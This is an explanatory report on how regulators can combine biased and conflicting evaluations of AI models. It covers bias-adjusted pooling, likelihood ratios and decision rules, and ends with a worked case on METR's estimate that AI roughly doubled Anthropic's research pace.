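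Forecasters with formal credentials had done worse over a longer period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If these are treated as yes-or-no questions, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts.

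Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still wasn't more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

Forecasts made in 2026 have also tended to be too low. In a survey that closed on 11 May, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR came third in the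 2025 survey, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts from January already looked much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several new models in a row exceeded its author's expectations.

*AI 2027* and the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified both predicted faster progress than occurred, which is a reason not to shift every forecast upward. There are too few dated forecasts from developers' staff to tell whether they predict better or worse than outsiders.

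### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

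The people who gave these self-reports had no obvious stake in the answer and had just done the work themselves. Self-reports can therefore be badly wrong even when the people giving them have no interest to declare. A survey such as Anthropic's of its own staff deserves caution for this reason, as well as because of the company's interest.

The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first one. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several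 AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task.

Programmers' expectations may still be useful. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If this estimate is right, people may be able to tell which tasks AI helps with most while misjudging how much it helps. The estimate also supports METR's suspicion that the tasks missing from the trial were the ones AI would have sped up most.

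In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for a small dataset. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

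METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may be of a kind that AI helps with less. Nobody measured their real productivity, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Without that measurement, a reader also shouldn't take 40 points off every self-report, since that figure comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

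### Records from another domain

Cooke's method uses questions from the experts' own field because skill in one field may not carry over to another. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned their reputation mostly by forecasting current events, and they underestimated AI progress by more than the AI experts did. In the 2025 survey, the same people came within a point on FrontierMath but were wrong about revenue by a factor of almost two.

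Track records help least with the most important questions, which are about long-term danger. A regulator can't settle those by checking which side better predicted benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

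It makes sense to keep a separate record for each kind of claim, as with interests. An evaluator might have 40 scored forecasts of benchmark results, three of threshold crossings and none about whether safeguards will hold. Its claims about safeguards should start with the same weight as everyone else's.

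## Combining the adjusted evaluations into one estimate and a decision

A regulator can estimate each evaluator's bias from house effects and past predictions, or from rougher evidence where those don't exist, but will still have several numbers for one model. In an invented example, four evaluators have measured how often a model completes a dangerous task, and the regulator has promised to require extra safeguards if the true rate is above 40%.

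| Evaluator | Reported rate | Standard error | Share of weight in an ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 4 | 49% |
| Contractor | 28% | 5 | 31% |
| Academics | 45% | 8 | 12% |
| Advocacy group | 60% | 10 | 8% |

The usual way to combine such results is inverse-variance pooling, which weights each one by 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error. The pooled rate is 28.7%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The threshold is four standard errors higher, so the chance that the true rate exceeds it appears to be about 1 in 40,000.

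That figure is unreliable. The developer gets almost half of the weight because it ran the most tests, but running more tests doesn't reduce its bias. The results also differ by much more than their standard errors would explain. Cochran's *Q*, a standard check, squares each result's distance from the average (measured in standard errors) and adds up the squares. Four results that differed only by chance would give a *Q* of about 3. These give 18.7, and chance would produce a value at least that large about three times in 10,000.

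Standard errors leave out a lot in real AI evaluations too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 runs of AI agents, so none of their disagreement came from sampling. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI grader, which people often use interchangeably, gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of the runs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

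When results differ by more than chance would explain, medical researchers usually use random-effects pooling, which estimates the extra variation and adds it to every result's error. In the invented case, this gives 36.2 ± 7.7. However, as Zou and Ding (2026) explain in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, the method assumes that the sources' errors average to zero, so a regulator who has good reason to think that developers score low on this kind of test can't include that in the estimate.

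### Bias-adjusted pooling

Bias-adjusted pooling does use it. The regulator shifts each result by its expected bias and then widens its error, because the expected bias may be wrong. If an evaluator reports *y* with standard error *s*, and the regulator expects a bias of *b*, give or take *t*, then

adjusted result = *y* − *b*, with weight *w* = 1/(*s*² + *t*²).

The pooled estimate is the weighted average of the adjusted results, and its standard error is 1/√(Σ*w*). The expected bias *b* is the earlier source correction, *u* × *d*, with a sign for its direction. A negative *b* means the evaluator reports too low a rate, so subtracting *b* raises the result.

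| Evaluator | Reported | Expected bias | Bias uncertainty | Adjusted | Total error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | −10 | 8 | 30 | 8.9 | 35% |
| Contractor | 28 | −5 | 8 | 33 | 9.4 | 32% |
| Academics | 45 | 0 | 8 | 45 | 11.3 | 22% |
| Advocacy group | 60 | +10 | 12 | 50 | 15.6 | 11% |

The pooled rate is now 36.5% ± 5.3 points, and the chance that the true rate is above 40% has risen from almost zero to about 26%. *Q* falls to 2.0, so the stated uncertainties are large enough to explain the remaining disagreement. The developer can no longer dominate the average by running more tests, because even a million runs would reduce its total error only from 8.9 points to 8.

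Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) set out this method in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. (This is Rebecca Turner, not the Turner who tracked down unpublished antidepressant trials.) For each study, assessors write a short protocol for an ideal version. They compare the real study with the ideal one to find flaws in how it was carried out, then compare the ideal study with the decision-maker's question. A flawless test of last month's version of an AI model would pass the first comparison but fail the second. For each bias, the assessors mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as not. The middle of the range becomes *b* and half its width becomes *t*, so the developer's row in the table corresponds to a range from −18 to −2.

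Their example was an injection for pregnant women that prevents a blood disease in later babies. Eight comparative studies existed, most of them poor, and Britain's official advisers had relied mainly on the two they considered most relevant. Turner's team adjusted all eight. The variance of the pooled result almost tripled, but the estimated benefit grew by about 10%, so the evidence for the injection remained strong. Four assessors judged the biases, and using each one's judgements alone gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, where 1 would mean no benefit. This agreement is reassuring, but the four were the paper's own authors and had agreed on a list of each study's flaws before judging how much bias those flaws caused.

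Some biases change a result in proportion to its size rather than by a fixed number of points. If a model lost a third of its successes because it lacked tools, a reported 20% should become 30%, but a reported 40% should become 60%. Turner and colleagues treat these proportional biases separately. The regulator should also work with the logarithm of the odds when rates are near 0% or 100%, since subtracting 10 points from a rate of 5% would give a negative rate.

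### Which assumptions drive the answer

The expected biases are partly guesswork, so the regulator should repeat the calculation with different ones.

| Assumptions | Pooled rate | Chance of exceeding 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 28.7 ± 2.8 | Almost nil |
| Shift the results but don't widen their errors | 34.3 ± 2.8 | 2% |
| Widen the errors but don't shift the results | 32.6 ± 5.3 | 8% |
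| **Main case** | **36.5 ± 5.3** | **26%** |
| Developer's expected bias is 0 | 33.0 ± 5.3 | 9% |
| Developer's expected bias is −20 | 40.0 ± 5.3 | 50% |
| Advocacy group's expected bias is 0 | 37.7 ± 5.3 | 33% |
| Advocacy group's expected bias is +20 | 35.4 ± 5.3 | 19% |
| Every bias uncertainty is half as large | 35.4 ± 3.6 | 10% |
| Every bias uncertainty is twice as large | 37.4 ± 9.2 | 39% |
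| Use only the academics, at face value | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 73% |

The pooled rate depends most on the developer's bias. Changing that bias by one point moves the rate by 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 for the advocacy group's bias. A regulator with a week available should therefore use it to find out how the developer ran its test, even if most of the public argument is about the advocacy group's motives.

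The last row shows what happens if the regulator excludes every evaluator with an obvious interest in the result. This amounts to assuming that three evaluators know nothing and the fourth has no bias, so it is less cautious than it may look. Turner and colleagues make the same point about medical reviewers who exclude weak studies and then treat the remaining ones as perfect.

Zou and Ding instead examine how the conclusion depends on the size of the biases. Their method sets one limit on how far any source may be off, in either direction, and then varies that limit. In the invented case, a limit below 6.6 points can't account for the disagreement among the four evaluators. At 6.7 points, the 95% interval around the unadjusted average of 28.7% reaches the threshold. Any bias large enough to explain the disagreement is therefore almost large enough to overturn the conclusion that the model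 is under the threshold. Zou and Ding suggest comparing such limits with each result's distance from the average, and three of the four results are more than 6.7 points away. Like house effects, their method can't detect a bias that every source shares, as they acknowledge.

Assessors seem to make better guesses when they see data first. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* reports that experts' opinions about bias were considerably more consistent when based on figures from earlier trials. In its two examples, data, opinion and several mixtures of the two all led to similar pooled results. That won't always happen. Another study gives its main finding in its title, *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*. An AI regulator has far less data to show its assessors, so it should probably choose larger values of *t* than a medical reviewer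 would.

### The objection to quality weights

A simpler method is to score every evaluation for quality and count the poor ones less. Sander Greenland and Keith O'Rourke objected to this in 2001 because giving a biased study less weight still leaves some of its bias in the average.

In the invented case, halving the weight of the developer, the contractor and the advocacy group raises the unadjusted average only from 28.7% to 30.4%. The developer's result is still 10 points too low and has the most weight. A weighted average also can't be higher than the highest result or lower than the lowest. If all four evaluators had missed a technique that raises the true rate to 70%, no set of weights could produce that number. Turner and colleagues add that quality scores ignore the direction of a bias, and that many of their items may be unrelated to bias.

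Doi, who developed a rival method called the quality-effects model, replies that the scores can usefully shift weight toward better studies even if they don't measure the size and direction of bias, as critics expected them to. This defence is reasonable when nobody can guess the direction of a bias, as with the academics here, but weaker for a developer, whose bias often has a predictable direction. Stone, Glass and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Comparison of bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis* that the quality-effects model may have fewer limitations than its rivals. Stone, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2024) compared six adjustment methods with two unadjusted ones on a set of ten trials. Doi co-authored both papers. Reanalysing real trials also can't show which method is most accurate, because nobody knows the true effect.

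The two ideas can be combined, since a poor method is a reason to raise *t* and a known lean is a reason to change *b*.

### Yes-or-no claims and statements against interest

Evaluators often publish only a verdict, such as that a model is under the threshold. The regulator can't average verdicts with percentages, but it can estimate how often each source would issue that verdict if it were true and how often if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The regulator multiplies its existing odds that the verdict is true by this ratio to get the new odds.

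Suppose the regulator thinks, before reading any verdicts, that there is a 30% chance the model is over the threshold. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| Verdict | How often, if the model is under | How often, if it is over | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: under | 95% | 50% | 1.9 for "under" | 18% |
| Independent evaluator: under | 90% | 10% | 9 for "under" | 4.5% |
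| Developer: over | 5% | 50% | 10 for "over" | 81% |

For the developer's reassurance, the calculation is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 18%.

The reassurance is weak evidence because this developer would often give it anyway. The same developer's admission that its model is over the threshold is strong evidence, slightly stronger than an equivalent warning from the independent evaluator, which would bring the chance that the model is over to 79%. The admission is a statement against interest, meaning that it harms the party making it and so is less likely to come from bias. The same applies when an advocacy group that campaigns against AI companies reports that a model is safe. If the group would report this for 40% of models under the threshold and 2% of models over it, the chance that the model is over falls to 2%.

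A statement counts as being against interest only if it harms the speaker, and developers can gain from announcing alarming capabilities. If developers with models under the threshold would make such an "admission" 30% of the time instead of 5%, the 81% drops to 42%. An admission that triggers a delay or expensive safeguards should get much more weight than one that only brings publicity.

When verdicts conflict, the regulator can multiply the ratios. If the developer says "under" and the independent evaluator says "over", the odds of 3 to 7 become

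(3/7) × 9 / 1.9 = 2.03,

which is a 67% chance that the model is over. This works only if the verdicts rest on separate evidence. The regulator also shouldn't start from the 26% in the pooling example and then apply the developer's verdict, because the developer's test results have already gone into the 26%.

Sometimes the regulator can get the individual judgements behind a verdict. *BayesJudge* (2026) proposes a statistical model for conflicting human and AI judgements of the same pairs of answers. It separates ambiguous cases from careless grading and from a grader's habit of preferring whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of the answers reveals that habit, and letting graders declare a tie reveals the ambiguous cases, both of which a majority vote would hide.

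### What silence means

A developer that says nothing about a test may have failed it. Suppose developers publish 90% of results that are under a threshold and 30% of those that are over. If the regulator knows that a developer ran the test, and the prior chance of being over is 30%, then silence raises the chance to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75%.

If the regulator doesn't know whether the developer ran the test, and half of developers never run it regardless of what their model can do, silence raises the chance only to 40%. Nearly every benchmark has models that nobody has tested on it, so a missing score is usually very weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if the developer published results from the same test for its last four models and then stopped. The easiest way to learn something from silence is to ask the developer whether it ran the test and require a truthful answer.

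In theory, sceptical readers can force developers to publish even poor results. If readers assume that a silent developer's result is average, developers with better results will publish them. The average among the silent ones then falls, which gives the next best a reason to publish, until only the worst stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players who had to guess the information weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and withheld more or less depending on what they expected.

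A regulator gets little feedback of that kind, because it rarely learns what a silent developer found. So it should write down in advance how it will treat a missing result. It shouldn't assume the worst every time, though, since in 2025 developers reported high scores on hacking tests that many forecasters had expected them to hide.

### Evaluators who share a funder

The pooling formula treats each evaluator's error as independent. If five evaluators share a donor, a set of tasks or a circle of friends, their errors may have a correlation of, say, 0.5. By the formula given earlier for correlated forecasting questions, the five are then worth

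5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7

independent evaluators. If each has an error of 8 points, their average has an error of 6.2 points rather than the 3.6 that five independent evaluators would give. Adding more evaluators from the same circle could never make the group worth more than two.

Correlation between the biases of even two sources can change the result. If the contractor in the invented case used the developer's tools, and the two evaluators' biases therefore have a correlation of 0.5, their combined share of the weight falls from 67% to 59%, the pooled rate becomes 37.6 ± 5.9, and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 26% to 34%. If all four evaluators also share an error that could be 5 points in either direction, that error adds 25 to the variance of the pooled rate, and no choice of weights can reduce it. Turner and colleagues assumed independent biases for simplicity, but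 they thought that biases were probably correlated across trials and that their results were therefore somewhat too precise.

The correlation is hard to measure without an anchor. A practical check is to leave out one funder's evaluators at a time and recalculate, much as Shang and colleagues replaced one company's grader at a time. In the invented case, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 50% without the developer's result and 16% without the academics' result. If the academics' result came from a single laboratory with a single donor, the regulator would want to know more about the laboratory and the donor.

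### When to report a range

The economist Charles Manski (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise numbers that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions that follow from different assumptions. The developer's 20% and the advocacy group's 60% are a fair example. Manski's general rule is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained", so a researcher should first report what follows from the assumptions that nearly everyone accepts.

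When results are missing, a single estimate depends on an assumption about them. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 30, fails at 50, and loses the other 20 to software crashes. Its success rate on all 100 tasks must be between 30% and 50%, depending on how many of the lost tasks it would have completed. Dropping the lost tasks gives 37.5%, just under a 40% threshold. That figure is right only if crashes were equally common on tasks the model would have solved and tasks it would have failed. But longer runs might well crash more often, and the model might have been making progress in those runs.

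The same approach works for bias. *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (2022) took a set of arthritis drug trials and, in its most demanding analysis, recalculated the pooled result with 839 sets of quality values. The evidence for the drug remained strong, so readers didn't need to agree on the values. In the invented case, the conclusion depends more on the values chosen. Suppose reasonable estimates of bias run from −20 to 0 for the developer, −10 to 0 for the contractor, −5 to +5 for the academics and 0 to +20 for the advocacy group. The pooled rate then ranges from 29% to 44%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold from 2% to 77%. The regulator should publish those ranges next to its preferred figures of 36.5% and 26%. If the threshold were 60%, the model would very probably be under it with every combination of values, and a single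 number would be enough.

Manski has also proposed a method that avoids averaging, which Villner and Bottai (2025) describe in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*. The analyst turns each study into an interval that should contain the true value, using experts' views of the largest plausible bias, and keeps only the values that lie in every interval:

| Evaluator | Reported | Largest plausible bias | Possible true rates |
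|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 25 points too low | 20–45% |
| Contractor | 28% | 20 points too low | 28–48% |
| Academics | 45% | 10 points either way | 35–55% |
| Advocacy group | 60% | 25 points too high | 35–60% |
| All four | | | 35–45% |

The answer can be surprisingly narrow, but one overconfident interval can ruin it. If the regulator believed that the advocacy group's estimate was at most 10 points too high, the group's interval would be 50–60% and would not overlap the developer's. That lack of overlap would mean that a study was flawed or, as Villner and Bottai add, that an assumption was unrealistic. The intervals in this table also leave out random error, so real ones should be wider.

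### Deciding at the threshold

A 26% chance of being over the threshold doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If missing a dangerous model costs *M* and holding back a safe one costs *H*, the regulator should act when the chance that the model is over is greater than

*H* / (*H* + *M*).

If a miss and a needless delay are equally bad, the regulator should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should act above 9%. At 26%, the two choices are about equally good when a miss is 2.9 times as bad as a needless delay. Two regulators could accept every number in the invented case and still make different decisions. They would learn more by discussing *M* and *H* than by arguing further about bias.

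Statistical tests can hide this choice. A regulator who demands 95% confidence that a model is dangerous before blocking it would allow this one, while a regulator who demands 95% confidence that it is safe would hold it back. Manski criticizes the similar convention in drug trials, where researchers usually allow a 5% chance of approving a treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. The theory behind the tests doesn't justify those percentages, and they stay the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous. The tests also allow for only two options.

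A regulator usually has more than two options, and could, for example, allow a limited release to vetted customers. The costs in this table are invented. The three middle columns show each option's average cost if the model has a 2%, 26% or 77% chance of being over the threshold.

| Option | Cost if under | Cost if over | At 2% | At 26% | At 77% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 100 |
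| Limited release | 3 | 8 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 8 |
| No release | 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 10 |

Each option has the lowest expected loss at one of the three probabilities. If the regulator trusts its 26% estimate, it should choose the limited release. If it can't narrow the range, it can use minimax regret, the rule Manski recommends. Regret is how much greater an option's loss is than the best option's would have been, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is also the limited release. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody agrees on them. But it would give the same answer if the chance of danger were one in a million, so it is a poor guide once the evidence is good.

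The regulator can also pay for an independent rerun before deciding. A rerun with a total error of 5 points would have slightly more weight than all four existing evaluations together. A result of 32% would lower the chance of exceeding the threshold from 26% to about 5%, and a result of 45% would raise it to about 61%. Either result could change the decision, so the rerun is worth paying for if it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

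## A worked case on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, one of a series in which the company judges the dangers of its own models. It wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). On 5 November, after eleven weeks of reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

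The factor of 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published promises about what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which reflects a fear that each model could help build the next one sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work caused the speed-up, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

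Anthropic wrote in August that it had not reached the threshold. It was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its models were becoming too capable for its best tests, SiliconANGLE reported. In early November it filed its S-1, the document a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public, and wrote there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How METR measured the speed-up

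METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

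The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

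The speed-up ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. Suppose Anthropic's models now gain 19 points a year. If they used to gain 10, the speed-up is 1.9, but if they used to gain 13.6, it is 1.4. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offered two possible explanations for the difference from 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its own internal benchmarks.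 The ratio in that analysis also depended heavily on the date used to split the trend, with one date giving 1.86 and another 4.28.

Unlike any data an outsider could collect, METR's data included models that Anthropic never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had described one of these, which appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Including the internal models makes that much harder to argue, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

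### Checking whether the claims conflict

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, while METR's estimate is for October. If progress was speeding up, "not yet" could have been true in July and "about twice" true in October. The gap in dates matters less because METR also reviewed the August report and judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

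They also describe different quantities. Anthropic's sentence was about how much faster *AI* was making its research. METR's factor of 2 is the whole speed-up, whatever caused it, on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR then guessed separately that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that makes AI's own contribution

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8,

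which is less than 2. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone accounted for a doubling. A reader can therefore accept METR's central figures and still accept Anthropic's sentence.

That doesn't put Anthropic under its threshold, though, because the policy's conditions are that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, even if the speed-up from AI alone is below 2. With a total speed-up of 2 and an AI share of 80%, both conditions would hold.

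METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's is the *fastest* sustained pace before AI helped much. If that was 12 points a year in the invented example, the speed-up under the policy would be 1.6. But AI was probably already helping a little by 2025, so the pace without any AI help may have been lower than METR's baseline, which would make the true ratio higher. A regulator could ask Anthropic for the baseline it uses and the scores behind it.

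Much larger numbers have added to the confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Both figures are consistent with a twofold speed-up, because faster staff can only produce better models by running experiments, which need computing power.

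Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a simple model of this. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to speed up by more than the total does. Writing *c* for the growth rate of compute and *m* for the old growth rate of efficiency, doubling the total requires efficiency to grow

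2 + *c*/*m*

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if the two used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 times if compute grew half as fast as efficiency. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, making labour *L* times as fast speeds up discovery by only √*L*. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

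The same model can convert staff's claims about themselves into a pace of progress. If compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast, and easy ideas don't run out, that pace is (1 + √*L*)/2.

| Claim about Anthropic staff | Speed-up of labour | Implied speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, late 2025 (median) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Staff survey about Mythos, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |
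| Slack polls, if staff doubled the true figure | 6 | 1.7 |

Because of the square root, exaggeration changes the result only a little. Even so, the agreement between the Slack polls and METR's estimate is weak support for either. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and nobody has measured how much labour and experiments matter to research at Anthropic.

### The same number in different words

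The private version of the August report, which Anthropic showed to METR, resolves most of the remaining disagreement. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

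Anthropic's estimate was just under 2, one of its indicators gave 1.97, and METR's index gave 1.9. The differences between these figures are far smaller than the uncertainty in any of them. METR's benchmark estimate is on the same side of the threshold as Anthropic's public claim. If that estimate's interval covered all of the uncertainty, there would be roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2.

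The close agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident in the number, because METR and Anthropic both worked from Anthropic's data. An error in the company's benchmark scores would affect both estimates.

The main difference is in the description. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, while someone who read the private version would have thought the odds were close to even. Competitors might have learned something from the figures behind the estimate, but it's hard to see how they could have used an admission that the total might exceed 2. This is about the closest thing in the public record to a draft whose published version differs in the publisher's favor. It is evidence about Anthropic's wording, not its measurements, so it wouldn't justify a regulator adding points to Anthropic's benchmark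 scores.

### Interests on both sides

A developer has an obvious reason to report that it is under its own safety threshold. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest share offering in history, and a company whose progress has doubled might well attract investors. The wording "may imminently meet" also suits a share offering because it warns buyers of a risk without conceding that the company has already passed the threshold.

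The finding was also politically useful to Anthropic. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and in early December he published principles for AI legislation that included a limit on how fast AI improves itself. When a British parliamentary committee asked about METR's assessment, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that the company "broadly" agreed with the conclusions and mentioned both of Amodei's essays. Anthropic's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an ordinary statement against interest, though it does show that the company isn't disputing the number.

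For its part, METR received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Some of its staff had friends in the industry, and one evaluator had talks about a job at Anthropic. Before the assessment came out, Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff were held to the same standard.

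It isn't clear which answer those ties would favour. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic might have backed the August wording or found a dramatic speed-up that supported Amodei's campaign. METR's mission would also favour a high number. Ties to Anthropic would most clearly favour the other half of METR's review, which concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. A regulator with limited time should examine the support for that judgement more closely than the support for the 1.9 figure.

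METR could check the effect of the job talks more directly by disclosing whether its main conclusion would have been the same without the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team, but not all of it, endorsed that conclusion.

### What the two had got right before

In the spring, METR criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but accepted its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

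Some of the faults it found were small, such as Anthropic counting one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized a staff survey. The more important objection was that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could replace researchers completely, and had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before then. Six months later, that speed-up was the central issue. METR itself found the speed-up, so no independent judge has confirmed that the objection was right, but Anthropic's broad agreement is some evidence that it was.

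METR's staff don't seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. *wunan's shortform* quotes a comment from late 2025 in which Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff were inflated. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. But in July Kwa (2026), also of METR, argued from the 8-fold rise in code that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and noted that colleagues disagreed. Because METR's staff held different views beforehand and the team's estimate came out higher than it had expected, METR is less likely to have found only what it wanted to.

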